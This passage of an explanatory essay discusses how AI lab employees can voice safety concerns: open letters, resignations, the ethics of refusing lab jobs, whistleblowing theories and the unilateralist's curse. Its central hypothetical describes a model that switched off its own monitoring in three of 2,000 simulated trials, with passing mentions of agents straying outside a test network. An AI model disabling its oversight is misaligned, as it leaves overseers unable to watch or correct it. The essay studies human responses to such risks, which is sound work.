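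Steele, Kirsch and Coxon had all signed Pacing the Frontier in July, as had Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who wrote about human extinction on the day Coxon resigned. Signing a mild statement in a large crowd may have made it easier to say something stronger alone, though the people most inclined to speak in September were always likely to have signed in July. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, written in October, credits Coxon with setting off a "preference cascade", in which people who have been hiding the same opinion reveal it in quick succession. The threshold model fits this sequence well, but so does the simpler explanation that the break-in had just given everyone a new reason to be afraid. Both probably contributed.

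The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tries to sustain joint action beyond a single letter. It began as a small, unofficial project to win stronger safeguards. Pamela Mishkin announced it two days after Coxon resigned. She said people at AI companies might be asking whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Unlike a one-off letter, a standing group can check months later whether a company has kept a promise. Employees who act together may also get some legal protection that a lone critic lacks, at least where their complaint concerns their own working conditions.

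Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motives of AI systems, filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published twelve of them on frominside.ai when Smartmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, described the project. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more, which he considered absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

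Viewers can't tell from these interviews how common such fears are. Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and that it had filmed a disproportionate number of safety staff. The research group AI Impacts conducted a broader survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered its question about human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 10 per cent and an average of 18 per cent. By comparison, Nanda's estimate looks fairly ordinary and Irving's looks much more pessimistic than most. But only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached replied to the survey, and worried people may have been more willing to reply.

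Some viewers will also suspect that frightening talk is a form of advertising, since a product that could end the world must be impressive. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told viewers they should definitely distrust her because the lab pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* called this the most honest answer, and added that the interviewees described the danger well but did not agree on a remedy. That disagreement is partly a weakness of testimony from individuals. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier did agree on a request, but they had to leave out most of their fears to do so.

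### When the employer endorses the letter

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Pacing the Frontier as companies. Anthropic supported it outright and mentioned that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI said only that the world might at some point need to control the pace of AI and that it hoped to contribute to the necessary tools. Employees of either company who signed were publicly agreeing with their own management, so signing may not have been an act of dissent.

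A sceptic would say that staff letters work when they put pressure on management. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued this, citing the OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return after the board removed him in 2023. The Google staff who protested against military work in 2018 also wanted something from their own employer. Pacing the Frontier addressed its request to the US government, and the signatories' companies could support it without changing anything they did. According to Smartmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. If he is right, a request for international tools gives them a respectable reason to carry on until the tools exist. The companies' leaders met similar suspicion when they called for a slower pace in September. The digital rights group Fight for the Future titled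 its 2026 statement *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*.

The other answer is that the signatories were objecting to the race itself, and that their managers may dislike it too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that each lab does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, yet all of them would be better off if they slowed down together. A chief executive and a frightened engineer can therefore both sincerely want a rule that would restrict their own company. Not every signatory simply repeated the company's position, either. Swante Scholz of Google wrote in the comments that he worried his company was making catastrophic risks more likely. On the first day, 267 people withheld their names, which suggests that signing didn't feel entirely safe to them, although they may have been as worried about strangers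 online as about their bosses.

The letter may also be more useful to officials because the companies supported it. Another of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said these officials know they can't judge the questions themselves, and a credible public statement helps them justify acting. If a company's lobbyists later oppose the tools an employee asked for, she can quote the company's endorsement.

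The sceptic is closer to the truth about the letter itself, which was more like lobbying with the employer's approval than dissent. It may still have helped prepare for dissent by showing over a thousand people that others shared their view. In September, after Coxon left, workers urged top executives at their own companies to pause development, a demand that the July letter had carefully left out.

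## The case for refusing the job or resigning

Some critics think a researcher who raises concerns from inside a frontier lab has already made her biggest mistake by taking the job. Joe Rogero tells engineers not to join because he thinks the labs mainly produce research that makes the most powerful models more powerful, and that none of them is on course to learn how to control a superhuman AI. If he is right, everyone who helps with that research brings extinction closer. He expects joining to be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". By the same reasoning, people who already work at a lab should leave.

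### Whether safety work is an exception

Rogero also argues against taking a lab job to work only on safety, as many applicants would say they intend to do. He says most safety work at the labs helps them carry on building, because a technique that makes a model easier to control often makes it a better product too. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique, and it also gave the companies chatbots they could sell.

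Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, applied a similar argument to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought safety researchers had no hope of catching up while engineers kept enlarging the models and connecting them to more of the outside world. A researcher who shows that a model can do something dangerous may give her colleagues the idea of building on it. If a rival company pulls ahead, her managers can move her to work she never agreed to do, leaving her to comply or lose her job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reducing jobs towards other roles, so the pressure may begin even before she is hired.

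Ellen also argued that a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers, even if the team can't keep up with the danger. He would rather the labs admitted they were scaling recklessly than hired people for "close-to-ceremonial roles". This is consistent with Nate Soares's report that lab employees' apparent calm reassured officials. But if a safety team does reduce the danger, some of the credibility it brings the lab is deserved, so Ellen's objection depends on the claim that such teams achieve little. Derek Shiller, who replied to Ellen, didn't think it at all obvious that safety research at big companies was ceremonial. If an insider persuades her manager to pause agents that stray outside a test network, the test is safer, even if the company also uses her work for publicity.

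Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of 80,000 Hours' advice on lab jobs, also replied to Ellen, saying that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers. 80,000 Hours calls the argument about acceleration "very powerful" and so warns readers off most lab jobs. But it guesses that a lot of research on getting models to do what people want reduces risk overall, even when that research also speeds up the field.

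It also suggests that faster AI progress might sometimes help. If researchers held back now while the supply of computing power kept growing, a later advance could come more abruptly and give people less time to adapt. An unusually responsible lab might also set standards that others follow. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety rules for increasingly capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year.

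Ellen rejected this reasoning. He pointed out that the labs were buying chips faster than manufacturers could supply them, so they were driving the growth in computing power. He also thought that staff at all three competing labs could justify racing by pointing to someone less careful. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, argues similarly that it may be good for a responsible lab to become more powerful, but that this can't be true of every lab at once. An applicant who relies on this argument therefore needs evidence about one particular company. 80,000 Hours suggests looking at what the company spends money on, because the employees she meets will mostly be sincere but "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions".

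Ellen complained that the 80,000 Hours job board advertised lab jobs as "handpicked" for tackling the world's most pressing problems without warning applicants about the employers. In response, its staff removed two of the jobs he had questioned. They also restored links to their own advice about lab work after discovering that these had accidentally disappeared from the listings. Later in 2024 another post, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, argued that organisations worried about AI should stop going out of their way to give OpenAI free resources. By then 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work, but it kept those.

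It has since become more alarmed about AI in general. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), it stopped advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and described AI as an "all-hands-on-deck" situation. This urgency doesn't settle whether people should work inside the labs. If little time remains, a good safety researcher is more valuable wherever she works, and any delay that refusals might cause is more valuable too.

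### If someone else would take the job

The main objection to refusing is that the company will simply hire the next person on its list. To see how much this excuses, suppose an engineer could measure the harm she would do in a job and put it at 10 units, so that her effect is −10. The units are only illustrative. The person who would replace her cares less about safety and would do 12 units of harm. Let p be the probability that the company fills the post if she refuses. By joining, she does her own harm and prevents whatever harm the replacement would have done:

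effect of joining = own effect − p × replacement's effect

If p is 0.9, the result is −10 + 10.8, or +0.8, so taking a harmful job makes the world slightly better. If p is 0.7, the result is −10 + 8.4, or −1.6, so she should refuse. The sign changes when p is 10/12, or about 0.83. Her justification for joining therefore depends on a fairly small difference in a probability she has no good way to measure.

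She may also be wrong that her replacement would do as much harm. 80,000 Hours argues that although hiring is imperfect, a job offer is some evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate. In a job that speeds up dangerous research, a better worker does more harm, so a less able replacement might do only 8 units of harm.

| Chance that someone else fills the post | Effect of joining if the replacement would do 12 units of harm | Effect of joining if the replacement would do 8 units of harm |
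|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | −2.8 |
| 0.7 | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| 0.5 | −4.0 | −6.0 |

If the replacement would be less able, the engineer does harm by joining even if the company is certain to fill the post. A real runner-up might be both less careful and less able, and the engineer would have to guess which difference mattered more.

She would also have to guess how her decision would affect the rest of the labour market. 80,000 Hours takes the companies' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they can't find as many good people as they want. If so, her refusal might leave them short of staff, or they might hire someone whose previous employer then needs a replacement. Joining would also mean giving up the good she could do elsewhere. If her next best job would do 3 units of good, the +0.8 becomes −2.2.

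The calculation also reduces the good that safety researchers can claim. Someone who would do 5 units of good in a safety job, with a 0.9 chance that a replacement would do 4, adds only 1.4. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that many more people want to join the labs' safety teams than the teams can hire, and that the next best candidate may or may not be much worse. An applicant who discounts the harm she might do because she is replaceable can't fairly count the good in full.

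Nobody knows the value of p, the applicant's own effect, or the replacement's effect. For safety research, people disagree about whether the applicant's effect is good or bad, which is what Ellen and Hilton were arguing about. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. The formula still shows how much someone has to believe when she says the company would otherwise have hired somebody worse.

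### Integrity, complicity and example

Many people would feel uneasy about taking the job even if the answer were certainly +0.8. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should accept merely because the outcome would be better leaves out his integrity, the connection between what he does and the convictions he lives by.

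80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case for not doing harmful work oneself, even if it would get done anyway. The researcher about to join a lab's safety team thought it reasonable to feel bad about working for a company that builds such a risky technology, even in a role that promotes safety. But someone who refuses the work to keep her conscience clear, knowing that a more reckless person will do it, leaves other people to bear the risk. Complicity seems a stronger objection to George's job, whose purpose is to make weapons, than to a job monitoring AI agents for signs of trouble.

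The calculation also treats each person's decision as separate. Suppose five people could do a job. Each can truthfully say that one of the others will take it if she refuses, so all five may think refusing is pointless. But if all five refuse, the post stays empty. Each refusal is therefore worth more if it influences the others. Ellen wanted people to stop presenting the labs as places where a newcomer could improve safety, so that talented idealists would think again before joining. A candidate who turns down an offer does little to bring this about unless she tells the recruiter and her friends why. Taking a job also influences people, since students may assume a company is acceptable if a safety researcher they admire has joined it.

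### What a resignation can tell people

Outsiders usually can't tell whether someone has resigned in protest or just found a better job. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* mentions two other researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who had recently left Anthropic to "start something new", which may have been their real reason. Colleagues sometimes learn more than the public does. When Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years, the explanation he published, *Career Update* (2025), was by his own account a "significantly shortened" version of the one he had sent to colleagues.

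A researcher who resigns quietly stops contributing to work she thinks is harmful, and she may also protect her friendships and her prospects elsewhere. But a quiet resignation gives nobody outside the company a reason to act.

Outsiders learn more from a resignation when the researcher gives her reasons, and those reasons are easier to believe when she gives up unvested shares by leaving. She can be sincere and still be mistaken, so outsiders need to know what she objects to and how they might check whether she is right. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned and complained of a lack of support. 80,000 Hours notes that the team had reportedly not received the 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised it. Outsiders could compare the complaint with that promise,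 and 80,000 Hours cited the episode as one reason for concern about OpenAI.

### Two departures in February 2026

On 9 February 2026, one researcher left Anthropic and another left OpenAI. Both published their reasons, but outsiders could learn much more from one explanation than from the other.

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. In his resignation letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote affectionately of his colleagues and proudly of his work there, which included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He warned that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He criticised Anthropic only briefly, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions,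 including inside the company, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say what those pressures were, who gave in to them or whether any safeguard suffered.

In a footnote to the letter, Sharma named two internal documents in which he had written about these pressures in more detail. One was about planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds", and the other was a proposal to strengthen Anthropic's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. Outsiders therefore know that he put his concerns in writing and that some of them involved accountability. An official with the power to demand documents would also know which ones to ask for.

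Sharma hadn't expected so many people to read the letter, which he described as an honest goodbye before a period of quiet. He said he would use that time to rest and reflect, which meant not becoming a public critic, at least for a while. It is a little unfair to judge a farewell to colleagues as if it were testimony, though he did post it publicly and many people took it as a warning.

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how its models were built and priced. She resigned on the Monday of the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave her reasons in *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, a New York Times essay carried by DT Next. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate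 them in ways nobody yet knew how to detect or prevent. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run.

OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements clearly, put them below ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence the answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but doubted that later ones would, because advertising revenue would give the company strong incentives to override the rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent. It had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abandoned the votes and made some private information public.

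Outsiders can check this prediction by watching whether, over several years of commercial pressure, OpenAI lets advertisers influence answers or loosens its rules on personal data. Hitzig also suggested alternatives. OpenAI could charge businesses more to subsidise free access, give an independent board binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, or hand control of the data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to its users. A legislator could consider any of these without knowing what Hitzig had seen at work. OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News asked for comment.

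Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* contrasted Hitzig's "real and imminent" concern with the "vague, unnamed crisis" in Sharma's letter. This is mostly fair, but Hitzig revealed very little from inside the company. She relied on published reports when she suggested that OpenAI might already be trying to maximise daily use of ChatGPT. Her former job helped her get attention, but a well-informed outsider could have written most of the essay. Confidentiality may explain much of the difference between her essay and his letter, because OpenAI had announced its advertising plans, while Sharma's criticism relied on internal documents that he couldn't share.

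The researcher who knows about a badly monitored test is closer to Sharma's position. She can still be more specific than he was, with something like this:

> I resigned because I disagreed with how closely the company monitors its models during tests before release. In March I objected in writing and asked for a specific change. I thought the answer was inadequate. I can't give details without breaking my contract, and I'm not claiming that anyone broke the law. I would have stayed if an outside evaluator had looked at the tests and told me I was wrong.

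Even this may disclose more than her contract allows, so she should show it to a lawyer first. But a journalist or official who read it would know which part of the company to ask about, and the company could respond to her by letting an evaluator investigate.

### What people give up by leaving

Someone who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026 would have missed the warning signs of May and the security alarm in June, so her knowledge of the company would have been out of date within weeks. Shiller gave this loss of access as a reason for some safety researchers to stay even if they have little influence. He told Ellen that those who stay can keep track of what the labs are doing, talk about the risks over lunch with the people building the models, and leave a written record of their objections. They can also expose a lab that does something flagrantly reckless.

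Ellen called that last possibility "the crux". If employees exposed dangerous practices, he would have some hope that safety researchers at the labs did more good than harm. Rogero is doubtful. He expects labs to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a new recruit may never see it. He thinks a whistleblower will probably lose access to sensitive research afterwards, and so has only one chance. She may also wait too long for proof that would convince outsiders. OpenAI's on-call staff examined the June alarm and let the test continue, which suggests that Rogero is right to worry that the evidence may be unclear.

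Resignations can also weaken the opposition that remains because, as Hirschman worried, the most concerned people may leave first. After members of its superalignment team resigned in 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team. It might have done so anyway, but the people who had left could no longer argue against it from inside.

Researchers who refuse a job or resign could still do useful work elsewhere. Rogero thinks anyone a frontier lab would hire for machine learning research is probably good enough to do high-quality research outside it, and he recommends policy work and independent research groups. The researcher who was about to join a lab observed that most of the promising approaches to AI safety began outside the labs, which adopted them later. Redwood Research's work on AI control is the most recent example. Some research needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, and someone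 who specialises in it will lose more by leaving.

The losses are smaller for someone deciding whether to join. An applicant has no inside knowledge or trusting colleagues to lose, and she can't yet worry anyone by leaving. If she distrusts the company and the job doesn't directly reduce risk, she has good reason to work somewhere else. An employee of three years has more to lose, and she can resign only once. Coxon's departure drew attention when the public was already alarmed, and the employee can't count on such timing. If she is prepared to leave over how a test is monitored, she should tell her manager while he can still change it.

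## When disclosure without permission is justified

A researcher whose company has rejected her written objection may feel that resigning isn't enough, because the people at risk still wouldn't know about the danger. Warning them may require breaking her confidentiality agreement. Philosophers have argued since about 1980 over when an employee may do this and when she must, mostly with car makers and rocket engineers in mind.

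The question is harder when the danger is a small chance of enormous harm. Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing a model that will manage customers' computer systems with nobody watching. No law forbids the release. In 2,000 simulated trials, the model switched off its own monitoring three times. The researcher who ran the trials thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the release will lead to the deaths of a million people. The company's head of safety has studied the same results and puts the chance at 1 in a million. The researcher is thinking of sending the results to a journalist.

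### The case for keeping the secret

Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that people often think whistleblowing needs a justification, which implies that there is something wrong with it. The company would first point to the researcher's promise of confidentiality. Nobody made her take the job, and her managers let her see the trials because she had agreed to keep such things confidential. She can't fairly accept the access and the salary, then treat the agreement as optional whenever she loses an argument. She had less choice about making the promise if every comparable employer demands the same one, and no promise obliges her to help conceal a crime. But this release is lawful, and the head of safety heard her out.

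She also owes something to her colleagues, who write frank reports about what went wrong because they expect only other staff to read them. After a leak, an engineer who notices something odd might mention it in a corridor instead of logging it, and the company might show the next set of results to fewer people. Both would make the next danger harder to spot. *Self trust within trust betrayal* describes hypothetical people in a family business, a military unit, an internship and an academic programme who have equally strong reasons to blow the whistle and to stay loyal to those who trusted them. Someone who feels no such conflict before exposing her team probably hasn't thought about it long enough.

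A leak could also help less careful developers copy the model, and a full account of how the model disabled its monitoring might help someone else disable monitoring on purpose. These risks are a strong reason to protect designs and methods, but a much weaker reason to hide the fact that three trials went badly, which she could report without explaining how the model works.

Delmas (2015) finds good reasons to condemn people who unlawfully take and spread government secrets, but recognises that leaks have also exposed serious wrongdoing and informed public debate. An AI company can't claim, as a government can, to keep secrets on behalf of citizens, although some of its secrets may be just as dangerous.

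### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test for when an employee may override these obligations. He was discussing engineers in large corporations, and a standard example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In the passage quoted by Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, De George permits an employee to go public about a product's safety if three conditions hold:

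1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. She has told her superiors about her concern.
3. If they don't satisfy her, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong.
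5. She has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

An employee who meets only the first three of De George's conditions may speak or stay quiet without doing wrong. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* treats all five as conditions for permission, which makes De George seem much stricter than he was. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* relaxes the third and fifth. It asks the employee to use only as many internal procedures as the danger makes reasonable, and to have good reason to believe that disclosure will probably work without unreasonable sacrifice. These differences hardly matter when the danger is a faulty fuel tank, but they change whether an AI researcher is permitted or obliged to disclose.

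### Applying them to the release

De George's first condition requires that the product will do harm. The researcher puts the chance that the release will cause the catastrophe she fears at only 1 in 1,000, so on a literal reading her case doesn't meet the condition. The condition suits cars better because their faults repeat. If a fault kills one driver in 100,000 and the company sells two million cars, an engineer can predict about 20 deaths, although she can't say who will die. The AI catastrophe would happen once or not at all, so the researcher can't use the record of earlier releases to check her estimate.

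The obvious fix is to count a serious risk as a harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, which is surely serious. On the head of safety's estimate, the average is one death. So whether the researcher meets the condition depends on the probability they disagree about. The condition would then also cover a great many people, since anyone at a frontier lab who shares Evan Hubinger's fear of human extinction could claim to meet it at any time. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* gives a version of the condition that requires evidence of a "serious and likely danger". That would exclude these people, but also someone who had correctly identified a 1 in 20 chance of disaster.

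She has already met the second condition by telling the head of safety. This step matters because he may know, for instance, that the released version can't reach the switch the model used in the trials.

Meeting the third condition could take too long. Suppose the board's safety committee next meets in seven weeks. If she waits for it, the model will have been running for a month before she may speak. OpenAI's security alarm in June 2026 came only weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. TU Delft's wording would let her skip the committee, which seems right if the danger is real. But she would be deciding how urgent it was, and a researcher who is wrong about the danger will usually be wrong about the urgency too. She can reduce this problem by asking the directors in writing to postpone the release until they have met. If they refuse to look at the results before the release, she has given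 the company a fair chance. *A Right to Warn* has the same difficulty, because it asks for protection for people who publish after other routes have failed.

She needs documents to meet the fourth condition, but copying them could breach her agreement. TU Delft's version requires only that the evidence be accessible. Like Mrinank Sharma, she could name the relevant documents and leave an official to demand them.

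Even the full logs might not be enough. They would show an impartial observer that the model switched off its monitoring three times, but not that the company was wrong to release it, since the head of safety drew the opposite conclusion from the same logs. Surveys of expert opinion, such as the one by AI Impacts, don't settle this either, because they concern AI in general rather than this model. Her case would be far stronger if the company had claimed in its safety report that the model had never tampered with its monitoring. The logs would then prove the claim false, even to an outsider with no opinion about catastrophe.

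She would find the fifth condition hardest to meet. The company might respond to publicity by delaying the release and fixing the fault, or it might dispute her results and release the model anyway. A rival might release a similar model a month later. If no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether she had prevented one. She would almost certainly lack the strong evidence of success that De George required. She might still have good reason to expect some success, for example if customers could refuse to install the model until the company had fixed it.

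Under De George's wording, hardly any AI researcher with this sort of worry has a duty to disclose. A researcher may be permitted to disclose if a risk can count as a harm and she has time to reach the board first. That is reasonable for someone who may be mistaken and could lose her job, but it gives the public little assurance that anyone will warn them.

### Complicity and the duties of a job

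Davis (1996) argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that accounts like De George's, which he called the standard theory, conflict with what we know about real whistleblowers. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued against the launch in January 1986, his managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart, killing seven astronauts. He later testified to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster.

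Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists Davis's three objections as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. The first is that whistleblowers often suffer heavily, although the standard theory is supposed to rest on a duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice, as Ethics Sage explains. The second is that there may be no harm left to prevent. Boisjoly's testimony couldn't save the astronauts, yet most people would call it whistleblowing and think he was right to give it. The third is that whistleblowers often fail to stop what they warn about, so a duty that depends on likely success would seldom apply to them.

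Davis based the duty to disclose on the employee's own part in the wrongdoing. As *Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing, 2023) summarises the theory, an employee ought to disclose her organisation's wrongdoing if doing so would keep her from being complicit in it. On this view, complicity is wrong whatever its consequences, so she does not need to show that disclosure will prevent anything.

If the company uses her trials to support a false statement about safety, she has helped to mislead the people who rely on it, and on Davis's theory she has a strong reason to correct the record even if the release will go ahead. Resigning wouldn't fully end her involvement, because the company would still be using her work. But if the company describes the results honestly and accepts a risk that she wouldn't, it is less clear that it has done wrong. She would have to show that exposing people to this risk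 is itself a serious wrong, which brings back the dispute over the number. The theory also oddly exempts a colleague on another team who came across the results by accident. He has contributed nothing to the release, so complicity gives him no duty to speak, although he may be the only person willing to.

Kline defends De George. He thinks Davis misunderstood the standard view and misread the famous cases, including Challenger and the Pinto. He also argues that complicity can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though disclosure can damage a company's reputation, put its staff out of work and lose its shareholders money. This is a good objection, because people living with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe care much more about whether the warning is true and what they can do about it than about the researcher's conscience.

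Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola disagree with both sides. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), they argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent may deserve praise but is not a duty, and that it becomes one when it is part of how an organisation holds itself publicly accountable. Jing explains that, on this account, people in an organisation depend on one another to perform their roles properly, so one person's misconduct threatens how the whole organisation works. Reporting it is then an ordinary part of the job, like an auditor querying a false invoice.

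In the case of the release, this approach considers what the people approving it knew rather than the probability of catastrophe. Suppose somebody removed the three failed trials from the summary they received. They couldn't do their job without that information, and the researcher would have a duty to supply it whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. If the approvers saw everything and approved the release anyway, she disagrees with them but has no institutional failure to report.

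Jing objects that the theory relies on organisations already being transparent and working well, and that secretive organisations that systematically do wrong won't correct themselves. Frontier labs are somewhere in between, since they publish safety reports but keep most of the evidence confidential. In a later paper, *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) suggest treating whistleblowing both as an ordinary organisational practice and as an extraordinary act of individual conscience. That seems the most useful approach for AI companies. The researcher has a duty to make sure the people in charge know what she knows. Once she has done that, disclosure outside the company needs the much stronger justification that De George was trying to describe.

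### The unilateralist's curse

So far we have considered one researcher deciding alone, but perhaps ten people have seen the trial results, and any of them could send the results to a journalist. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this makes a mistaken disclosure much more likely than each person would expect, even if all ten care only about the common good.

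Suppose that disclosure would in fact do more harm than good, and that each person has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it right. Each has a 90 per cent chance of correctly keeping quiet. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 per cent. The chance of at least one mistaken disclosure is therefore about 65 per cent. In general, for N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake:

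chance of at least one mistaken disclosure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 50 people, the chance that at least one wrongly discloses rises above 99 per cent. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish, because the person who acts is the one who errs most in favour of disclosing. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each person becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Most directly, the ten can share their evidence and reasons. A researcher who can't consult the others can still correct her own estimate by supposing that everyone else has looked at the results and decided against disclosure. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever the benefit looks positive. If four people can act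 and can't consult one another, each should act only when the apparent benefit is at least as large as a typical error in their estimates. The ten can also agree to follow the group's decision, made by a vote if possible, even if some of them still disagree with it, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought".

A vote protects very well against independent mistakes. In the example above, the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. But suppose that disclosure would be right, and that fear and loyalty leave each person with only a 30 per cent chance of favouring it.

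| Situation | Chance of disclosure if each person decides alone | Chance of disclosure if all ten follow a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure would be wrong, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of favouring it | 65 per cent | 0.015 per cent |
| Disclosure would be right, and each person has a 30 per cent chance of favouring it | 97 per cent | 5 per cent |

In the second case, deferring to the group would almost guarantee silence. This is a serious problem if everyone the researcher consults has the same employer. Her colleagues have unvested shares in the company, know the same managers, and could lose their jobs over a leak. If nine of them advise her to keep quiet, they may have judged the release independently, or they may all be afraid of being fired.

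Her colleagues have also read the same logs and listened to the same head of safety, so their errors won't be independent. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would fall back to 10 per cent, but a vote would also be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The more their errors overlap, the less she needs to worry about the unilateralist's curse, but she also gains less by consulting them.

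Bostrom and colleagues recognised the danger of too much conformity. They discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people cleared to read the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them. They replied that people may remember the leaks that turned out well more readily than those that didn't, and that an imagined vote might include outsiders. They also admitted that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past by counteracting a strong habit of deference. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites their admission that the historical record may not favour conformity.

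Their mathematics is sound, but the researcher also needs to know whether the people around her are more likely to disclose too readily or to keep quiet too long, and she can't use the mathematics to determine that. At an AI company whose staff face dismissal for leaking, keeping quiet too long seems more likely for embarrassing facts about safety. Disclosing too readily is more worrying for technical secrets, where a single mistake could permanently release a dangerous method. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues note that only four governments were thought to possess the secret at the time, and each had chosen to keep it.

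The same reasoning applies to the company. If five labs could release a model like this one and four decide it is too dangerous, the lab most optimistic about the risk will still release it. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example, in which one of twenty countries decides to cool the planet while the others hold back. An employer that asks the researcher not to rely on her judgement alone should be willing to let outsiders check its own.

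She could look for advisers who don't depend on the company, such as a retired safety researcher or an engineer from another industry, and describe the problem without revealing the model or the results. They will be less afraid than her colleagues but will also know less. She can't take the results back once she sends them to a journalist, whereas a public official who can examine the logs and keep the technical details secret would judge the evidence before it becomes public. The official may agree with the head of safety, and she should decide beforehand whether she would accept that answer.

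## Raising objections while being hired or funded

Someone applying to a frontier lab can object to its work before she has any obligations to it, except perhaps a confidentiality agreement covering the interviews. She has no manager there to punish her and no unvested shares to lose. If she has another offer, the worst the company can usually do is reject her, and she can take the other job.

Objecting tends to cost a researcher more later if the company does well. Suppose a lab offers her 4,800 shares worth $20 each, vesting over four years, and a rival offers a package of similar value. She can turn the lab down over its safety practices and lose almost nothing. If she joins and the price reaches $100 after eighteen months, the 3,000 shares she doesn't yet own are worth $300,000, about three times the value of the whole grant when she accepted it. A rival may not match that. The sums are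 far larger at Anthropic. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial price, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026).

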